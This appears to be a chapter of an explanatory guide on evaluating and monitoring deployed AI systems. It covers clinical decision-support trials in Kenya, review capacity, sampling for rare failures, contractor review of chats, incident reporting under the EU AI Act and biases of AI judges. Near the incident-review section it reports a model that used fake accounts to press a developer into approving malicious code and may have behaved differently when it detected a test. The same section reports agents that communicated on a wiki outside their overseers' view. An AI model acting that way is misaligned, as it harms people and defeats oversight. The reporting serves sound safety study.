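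To look for such failures, an organisation can first try the system on local cases, then run it alongside existing practice without using its output, have experts compare the two, and finally let some staff use it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, did a version of each step with AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship but aren't doctors.

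### Trying it on local cases

The organisation's own records are a good source of test cases. A housing association that wanted to adopt the imaginary assistant for tenants could run it on 200 randomly chosen past messages and have repair staff grade the answers. It would also need a separate set of emergencies, because 200 ordinary messages might not include a gas leak. The assistant should not see anything staff learned later, such as an engineer's report, because that would make the messages much easier to answer.

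Penda introduced its first version of AI Consult in February 2024. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team then audited 100 random cases, scoring the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team found no harmful advice and gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The remaining case had too few notes to judge.

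A larger review found some. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of Kenyan physicians examine 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), including 37 with major safety concerns (2.5%). If 7.8% of the audited cases had also contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been:

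(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.03%

Chance therefore can't explain the difference, and the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. For major concerns alone, the probability of finding none would have been about 8%. The larger review also has limits, because one physician raised ten of the 37 major concerns, and a later check found that many were matters of judgement. Still, an organisation shouldn't rely on 100 cases graded by the team responsible for the tool.

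Local tests also need to cover how the advice reaches people, because grading the model's answers doesn't reveal problems with when or how they are shown. Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version of Penda's tool, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt it to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Penda first tried having the tool check the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change the plan. An early design also showed nothing when the tool had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

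### Running it silently

In a silent trial, the system processes live cases but staff can't see its output. The organisation can count the alerts and compare them with what staff decided, with no risk of bad advice reaching a patient. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who didn't yet have access to it, while their colleagues used it openly.

Independent physicians then graded visits from both groups without knowing about the tool. They found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final signal for diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. These signals were informative, although a green one did not rule out an error. For the choice of medical tests, the error rates were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colours were almost useless. An organisation that discovers this during a silent trial can fix or remove those alerts before staff learn to ignore them.

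A silent trial can't show whether staff will act on a model's output. When Penda's live use began, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda's team watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had become too slow when many people used it at once. They made it faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how their use of the alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

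Withholding useful advice can also do harm. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Penda's reviewers thought that heeding them might have prevented the lapse in care. An organisation should therefore keep a silent trial short and decide beforehand whether someone will check the most serious alerts, even if intervening makes the comparison less clean.

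### Grading real visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the new version. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. The study had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, grade the clinicians' work, whereas developers' A/B tests often measure what users like.

The physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. They saw the patient's history, test results, diagnosis and treatment, but not whether the clinician had used AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. After the first month, which Penda treated as a time for clinicians to get used to the tool, the group with AI made fewer errors of every kind:

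| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

The last column makes it possible to work out the error rates themselves. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits is an absolute reduction of 1 / 13.9, or 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, then:

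rate without AI = 7.2 / 0.127 ≈ 57%

rate with AI = 57% − 7% ≈ 49% (before rounding)

The tool helped, but by the physicians' standards about half the treatment plans still contained a meaningful error. An organisation that had judged the tool on its first month would have seen treatment errors fall by only 4%, with an interval that included zero.

When two physicians graded the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement like this affects both groups and usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it probably didn't create the result.

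A more serious limit is that the physicians graded notes rather than consultations. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their typical note was 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A grader can't tell from a note whether a clinician forgot to ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. Longer notes could therefore explain part of the large improvement in history-taking, though they are less likely to explain the better choices of medicine.

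The typical visit also took longer with AI, 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, which matters in a busy clinic. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so a test by people with no stake in the tool was an important next step.

### Whether patients did better

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients have no recorded answer. Patients' later behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got what they wanted.

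*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomised trial of nearly the same tool in Penda's clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit for unresolved symptoms or an unplanned trip to hospital. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which group each patient was in.

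Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

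The physicians again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, but the trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever. That comparison covered a small group, but it is a reason not to take higher ratings as proof that care improved.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which results to measure. Changes in immediate results are easier to attribute to the model, while results such as the death rate matter more but have many other causes. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. Few organisations can run a trial of that size, so most will have to combine expert grading with direct measures of what staff do, such as which drugs they prescribe.

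### Evaluating a system and overseeing its output

The physicians who graded Penda's visits were evaluators. They judged how well the system worked across thousands of cases, too late to help those patients. A clinician who received an alert acted as an overseer, judging one piece of advice and able to reject it before it affected anyone. McAlister (2025), in *Rethinking AI Workflows*, similarly distinguishes human checks within a system's workflow from later audits. An organisation needs both, because an overseer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice that 8% of the advice is harmful.

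The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

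The duty will apply to the uses listed above from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules after work on technical standards and national enforcement fell behind. The National Law Review explains that AI built into products such as medical devices belongs to a separate group, and the rules for that group apply from 2 August 2028.

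People who can reject bad advice don't always do so. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a cure-all. In the 2024 review of Penda's tool, clinicians included at least part of 67 of the 115 pieces of harmful advice (58%) in their final notes. The tool helped them reduce the risk in only 118 of the 547 records (22%) that already had a safety problem.

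These figures probably overstate how much clinicians trusted bad advice. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major concerns, the tool had left something out in most of them, for example by endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing might have made the same mistake without AI. Clinicians also trusted the tool too little at times, keeping to a risky plan in 362 consultations despite its helpful advice.

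Warning staff about automation bias isn't enough, so an organisation can test its overseers in a training exercise that mixes correct and faulty advice. It can then count how often they accept the faulty advice and reject the correct advice.

### When output outruns review

Even careful overseers need time to check a model's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI. The measure of output was pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for checking before they are added to the product.

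At one company, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by an estimated 1.5, and it is unclear how much of the remaining increase came from AI. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 because it also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

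The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to make:

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or discussed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
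| Approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| None | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without human review. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading or a quick glance, and the records don't distinguish the two.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. That is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have reversed more changes if weaker review had let through a lot of obviously broken code.

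The measure can't show that the code was as good as before. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and people were examining less of the code. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old code or new. Security flaws and code that is hard to maintain may not cause visible problems for months, which is one reason to keep tracking a system in use.

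He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the amount and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. A company could also have experienced engineers closely examine a random sample of accepted changes, including some that nobody had reviewed. This would take far less work than reviewing everything and could reveal unnoticed faults.

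## What do people look for once a model is in public use?

A popular chatbot receives millions of requests that nobody thought to test before release. Its answers can also become wrong as the world changes. If the gas company changes its emergency number, the imaginary assistant for tenants will start giving dangerous advice even though nobody has altered the assistant.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report published in March, sort monitoring into six kinds. They worked from 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025 with federal agencies, companies and researchers. The last column of this table applies their categories to the tenants' assistant:

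| Kind of monitoring | Question | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Repair staff read a sample of answers each month and mark the mistakes |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Engineers find out why replies are slow on Monday mornings |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to its users? | Researchers watch tenants use it, and staff read complaints |
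| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Security staff decide whether a strange run of messages is an attack |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | A lawyer checks whether its answers about eviction are lawful |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Researchers check whether tenants who speak little English now wait longer for repairs |

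Software can do most of the operational monitoring, such as counting failed requests. It can also count how many tenants ask the same question twice, but a person has to read the conversations to learn whether the first answer was wrong, unclear or just unwelcome.

People who read samples every month may become stricter or more lenient, which can look like a change in the system. To check for this, a team can slip some old conversations into each new sample. If staff passed 90% of a set of answers in January but pass only 80% of the same set in June, they have become stricter.

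Complaints can reveal new kinds of fault, but they are a poor measure of how common a fault is. A workshop participant warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Suppose the housing association's assistant gives 100 of 1,000 tenants a bad answer. If 20% of those tenants complain, and so do 2% of the other 900, the association will receive 38 complaints. More than half of them, 20, will be about a fault that affected a tenth of the tenants. Complaints can also miss faults, because a tenant who believes the assistant's bad advice may not complain.

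Field studies, in which researchers observe people using a system in its real setting, can find problems that never appear in logs or complaints. These studies can include tenants who gave up on the assistant and employees who use a chatbot on a personal account at work. But they are slow to start, and one participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the excerpts from the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

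### What organisations still don't know how to monitor

Workshop participants often didn't know what to measure, which tools to trust, or what to do when they found something unusual. They also lacked reliable answers to compare the system's outputs with, because labels for live data can arrive late, cost a lot or not exist.

Information often doesn't reach the people who need it. A developer may not know how another company is using its model, and that company can't inspect the model to find the cause of a fault. Companies also have little incentive to report their own incidents. Public incident databases use different criteria. Participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a rise in recorded incidents may partly reflect journalists' interest. A harm that affects thousands of people slightly may never produce an incident anyone would report.

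Rao and colleagues record what practitioners find difficult but don't test solutions, and they leave open how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. Human review is expensive, and reviewers may not keep up as a system gains users. Automated monitoring scales better, but someone has to establish that it detects the right things. The right balance will depend partly on how rare the failures are and how much harm each one does.

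### Sampling for rare failures

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one harmful one is:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If a problem occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, reviewers who read a sample of 3,000 have only a 26% chance of finding a case. For a 95% chance, they need to read about 30,000 conversations, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. If they read 3,000 and find no cases, they can conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, ten times the actual rate.

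Finding one harmful conversation shows what can go wrong but gives a very poor estimate of how often it does. To estimate the rate to within about 20% either way, the team needs roughly 96 harmful conversations:

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

Finding that many in a random sample would mean reading almost a million conversations. Teams therefore often use an automatic filter to choose what people read. Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

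| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers now have 10,079 conversations to read, and about one in 126 is harmful. This is a large improvement, but more than 99% of the conversations are still false alarms. If reviewers mistakenly mark 2% of those as harmful, they will report about 200 harmless conversations alongside the 80 harmful ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every conversation the first marks as harmful before the team publishes a rate.

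A more sensitive filter catches more harmful conversations but gives reviewers more to read. If it caught 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have 50,090 to read. They would find 15 more harmful conversations, but would have to read about 2,700 extra conversations for each one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

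People also need to read some conversations that the filter didn't flag. Otherwise, the team can't tell what share of the harmful conversations the filter catches. The 80 in the queue could be out of 100 or out of 1,000. A filter can also miss a whole kind of failure. For example, one that looks for the word "gas" would miss a tenant who mentions a smell of rotten eggs.

Only about one in 49,500 unflagged conversations is harmful, so reading 3,000 at random gives a 6% chance of finding one. If the filter gives each conversation a score, reviewers can concentrate on those just below the cutoff. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed cases are among the 20,000 conversations with the next-highest scores. Reading 3,000 of those at random gives about a 91% chance of finding at least one. The filter may give a new kind of harm a score near zero, so the team should still read a random sample of conversations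 with very low scores, as well as any that led to a complaint.

Sampling can measure how well a model treats people in danger, but it can't help the people whose conversations nobody reads. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, about 1.35 million people would have such conversations each week. Spending five minutes on one conversation per person would take over 3,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages, so the model has to respond well to most people in distress without human intervention.

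### Project Lily

OpenAI also pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible answers, under the internal name Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the work based on leaked instruction guides, workplace messages and users' prompts. The project is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews of chats in which users appear to be planning to hurt others.

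A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. Under one guide, answers should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help, and be clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Contractors are also training the model to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

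The written summary is sensible because a rater who has misunderstood the request may misjudge every answer to it, and the summary makes the misunderstanding easier for someone else to spot. But the contractor still can't ask the user what they meant.

Project Lily uses contractors' ratings to fine-tune a model that has already been released. Its contractors see what people actually ask, whereas InstructGPT's contractors at first had to invent many of their requests. If users start bringing ChatGPT a new kind of problem, contractors can rate answers to it and OpenAI can use those ratings to improve the model. The ratings are less suitable for estimating how often ChatGPT fails, because contractors choose their own tasks and the answers they rate may not include the one the user received. Some contractors on OpenAI projects have also lost their jobs for having AI do their work.

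### The privacy of reviewed conversations

Project Lily's dashboard doesn't show usernames, but it sometimes shows a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, such as what they have used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them.

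OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. According to its description, the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too much or too little when context is limited, especially in short texts. Contractors have instructions to escalate tasks that contain personal information or possible safety concerns. Escalation can prevent further exposure, but only after at least one contractor has read the information.

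Removing names also may not be enough to make someone anonymous. A conversation that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job could identify a person even if no single detail would. The memory summary increases this risk, but it can also help a rater see, for example, that a harmless-looking diet plan could be a terrible answer for someone who has described an eating disorder. OpenAI could reduce the risk by hiding the summary unless a contractor needs it to judge an answer.

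Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, but only for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

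In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data. The court judged this from the collecting organisation's point of view, so it doesn't matter whether the recipient can identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had this duty from the moment it collected a conversation, even if hiding usernames meant no contractor could work out who wrote it.

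Two ChatGPT users have also filed a proposed class action in the United States. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege in their complaint that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

Asking for permission could make the reviewed conversations less representative. People who discuss their health or marriage may be more likely to refuse, so a developer would see fewer of the conversations in which a bad answer could do the most harm. Secretly reviewing conversations would be a poor way to avoid this problem. A developer can instead pay volunteers to have realistic conversations on sensitive subjects, or ask experts to write them.

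### Clinicians' ratings of replies to people in distress

An ordinary rater may not know what a good answer is in some conversations. If someone writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, a reply that agrees could strengthen the delusion, while a blunt correction could drive the person away. OpenAI's example of a good reply acknowledges the fear, says that no aircraft can steal thoughts, and encourages the person to contact a professional or someone they trust.

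OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, in October 2025 to improve such replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed in one or more ways, by writing ideal replies, analysing or rating the model's replies, or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations, comparing the updated GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI also used automated tests and estimated the change in live conversations:

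| Subject | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in automated tests | Estimated fall in substandard replies in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | From 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | From 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% (507 replies) | From 50% to 97% | About 80% |

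The clinicians' column compares the update with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The smaller improvements in the clinicians' column therefore don't show that the automated tests overstated the improvement.

The clinicians' figures are also relative. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 39% fall could mean that undesired replies went from 50% to about 31%, or from 10% to about 6%. Even the underlying rates would describe deliberately difficult conversations, not ordinary use.

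Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time, but these percentages don't show how much of the agreement came from shared judgement rather than chance. If the clinicians called half the replies desirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called 80% desirable, chance agreement would rise to 68% and kappa would fall to between 0.09 and 0.28.

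As with the physicians who graded Penda's visits, random disagreement among the clinicians probably didn't create the improvement. Some of the disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in clinical practice. But a shared preference for one model's style could create a false difference, so clinicians shouldn't know which model wrote a reply. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention whether these clinicians knew.

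OpenAI already tested its models for suicide and self-harm, and it decided to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests before future releases. Monitoring is useful here because it lets OpenAI test the next model for problems that came up in public use of an earlier one.

### Later work on long and ambiguous conversations

A message that looks harmless can mean something different after a user has described a plan to hurt someone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries". A model writes these short, temporary notes about earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts helped decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context it should cover, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

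In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI doesn't say who or what gave these scores. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about suicidal thoughts could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as dangerous. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

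In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several developers. To make the simulations more realistic, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but sometimes still responded poorly in less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Simulation lets researchers test many models without putting anyone at risk, but it can't show whether a real person would feel better or seek help.

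OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) describes an open test that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop. Besides emergencies, the test covers subjects such as everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. Most people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings aren't in an emergency, and a model trained to treat them as if they were could be unhelpful or alarming.

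### What reviewers decide after an incident

Suppose a tenant reports a smell of gas and the assistant replies that a plumber will call on Monday. Reviewers have to decide four things:

- **Fault.** Did the assistant do something wrong, or did it correctly pass on a bad instruction from the housing association?
- **Severity.** What harm occurred, and what could have happened if the tenant hadn't called the emergency number anyway?
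- **Cause.** Did the model misunderstand the message, use an outdated document, or follow a badly written prompt?
- **Remedy.** Should the association correct a document, retrain the model, add a safeguard, or switch the assistant off?

Logs and automatic tests can help with all four, but people have to decide what counts as wrong and how much risk to accept. To find the cause of an error, reviewers can rerun the conversation with one thing changed at a time, rather than treat the model's own explanation as proof. If correcting the document fixes the answer in 100 reruns, the document probably caused the error. Reviewers should then test similar messages, since a fix that works for "smell of gas" might still fail for "rotten eggs".

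People did much of the work in the review of an AI agent's behaviour in July 2026. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations and judged that the model's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were often invalid. The model frequently recognised the harm when they asked it directly, yet attacked anyway, so a mistaken belief about being in a simulation couldn't fully explain the behaviour. They therefore advised evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

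The institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they were responding to signs of a test. The answer affects the remedy, since an improvement that depends on those signs may not continue in public use.

That incident happened during a test that reached the outside world. Other agents have caused incidents when no outside assessor was there to notice. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents that ran their own message board on a German wiki. In September 2026, no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. OpenAI has announced a voluntary disclosure framework, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that lawmakers should expand existing laws to cover these incidents. A company that decides what to disclose can withhold the details outsiders need to check its conclusions about fault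 and cause.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act makes some monitoring compulsory. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk AI systems must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data about each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

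The provider must report once it finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the investigation needs longer, it can send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

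These duties are part of the high-risk rules that the EU has delayed until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products. A company that sells a hiring system in December 2026 still has time to prepare, but would be wise to start collecting incident data now.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also accept specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

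Fortune reports that the Act may require disclosure of incidents like OpenAI's. Whether it does depends on the harm in each case. If agents leave messages for one another on a wiki, they may not cause a serious incident in the legal sense, even if this is an important warning to the people who oversee them. A team that reviews only legally reportable incidents would miss such warnings.

Reviewers may also need to preserve a faulty system while others try to repair it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. But users need protection quickly, as they did when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Before repairing a system, a team should save the model version, its instructions, the documents it used and the relevant logs so that investigators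 can reproduce the failure.

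## When can an AI judge take over from human raters?

AI judges already label training text, score answers during fine-tuning and check live conversations. Before an organisation replaces its raters with one, it needs to know where the judge's ratings differ from the raters' and whether those differences would change a decision.

### How an AI judge works

Most AI judges are ordinary language models with written instructions. The developer gives the model the user's request, one or more outputs to judge, a rubric and a format for the verdict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) told each of eight models that it was an expert US physician and showed it, in random order, eight unlabelled answers to a doctor's question. Each model scored every answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked them.

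A developer can also get a score without having the model write anything. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, asked for a digit from 1 to 5 and recorded the probability the model assigned to each digit. If a model assigns 30% to 3, 60% to 4 and 10% to 5, the score is 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8.

Small changes to an AI judge's instructions can ruin its grading. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), "strict" instructions that included two sentences of marking policy spoiled 14 of 17 models' grading of a computer-science exam. Two of those models gave students an average of zero. Instructions that called the grader "rigorous" or "exacting" but left out the policy sentences each affected only 2 of 13 models, so the policy probably did more damage than the tone.

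Expert guidance can make an AI judge much better. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that a judge built with experts' guidance agreed well with them about which sources were bad (kappa 0.79). Without the guidance, Claude agreed with them barely more than chance (0.03).

The main reasons to use an AI judge are cost and speed. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that labelling by expert oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour. At Lowe's, a US home-improvement chain, a judge scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day, as Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*. At one minute per record, human raters would have to put in more than 800 hours of work between them each day. A judge can also read all of a long document that a hurried rater would skim.

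### Known biases

In a pairwise comparison, a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families compare the same pairs of answers in both orders. The judges picked a different winner after the swap 55% of the time. Tossing a coin would change the winner only half the time, so the order must have influenced the judges.

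Those were fairly old open-weight models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found large differences in position bias, even between models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no preference for either position, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one position about 62% of the time. Flash also scored above 0.95 out of 1 for consistency when it judged the same items again, so repeating a judgement in the same order doesn't reveal this bias.

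The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This cancels the judge's preference for a position but also discards any weak, genuine preference between the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the order lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately tricky comparisons.

Length bias is less predictable. Norman and colleagues found almost none when they tested 21 judges with a single set of instructions. But in *Judging the Judges*, some models preferred answers padded with filler, while Claude preferred the shorter versions. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when human raters called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time. A developer therefore needs to test its own judge with the exact instructions it plans to use.

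Judges may also prefer their own answers. Ansari and colleagues measured this by comparing ranks for the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is two places. A model doesn't look biased under this measure just because it writes good answers. On 620 questions from practising doctors, all eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The researchers had hidden the models' names, and revealing them slightly reduced the bias.

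An AI judge's preference for its own answers can extend to answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues never had a model judge its own answers, but each judge gave its own model family 3 to 8 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Familiarity may be one cause, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

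Studies differ on whether AI judges favour themselves or related models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured themselves, 9 were biased against themselves and 3 were close to neutral. *CAREBench* found no strong sign that its judges were easier on their own model families. The tasks and measures differed, so a developer can't assume a particular bias, but choosing a judge from a family that isn't being tested is a simple precaution.

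Some AI judges are too lenient. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) used an AI judge to check facts in meeting summaries. When two human annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had been too lenient 87–94% of the time.

### Why agreement with people is an incomplete test

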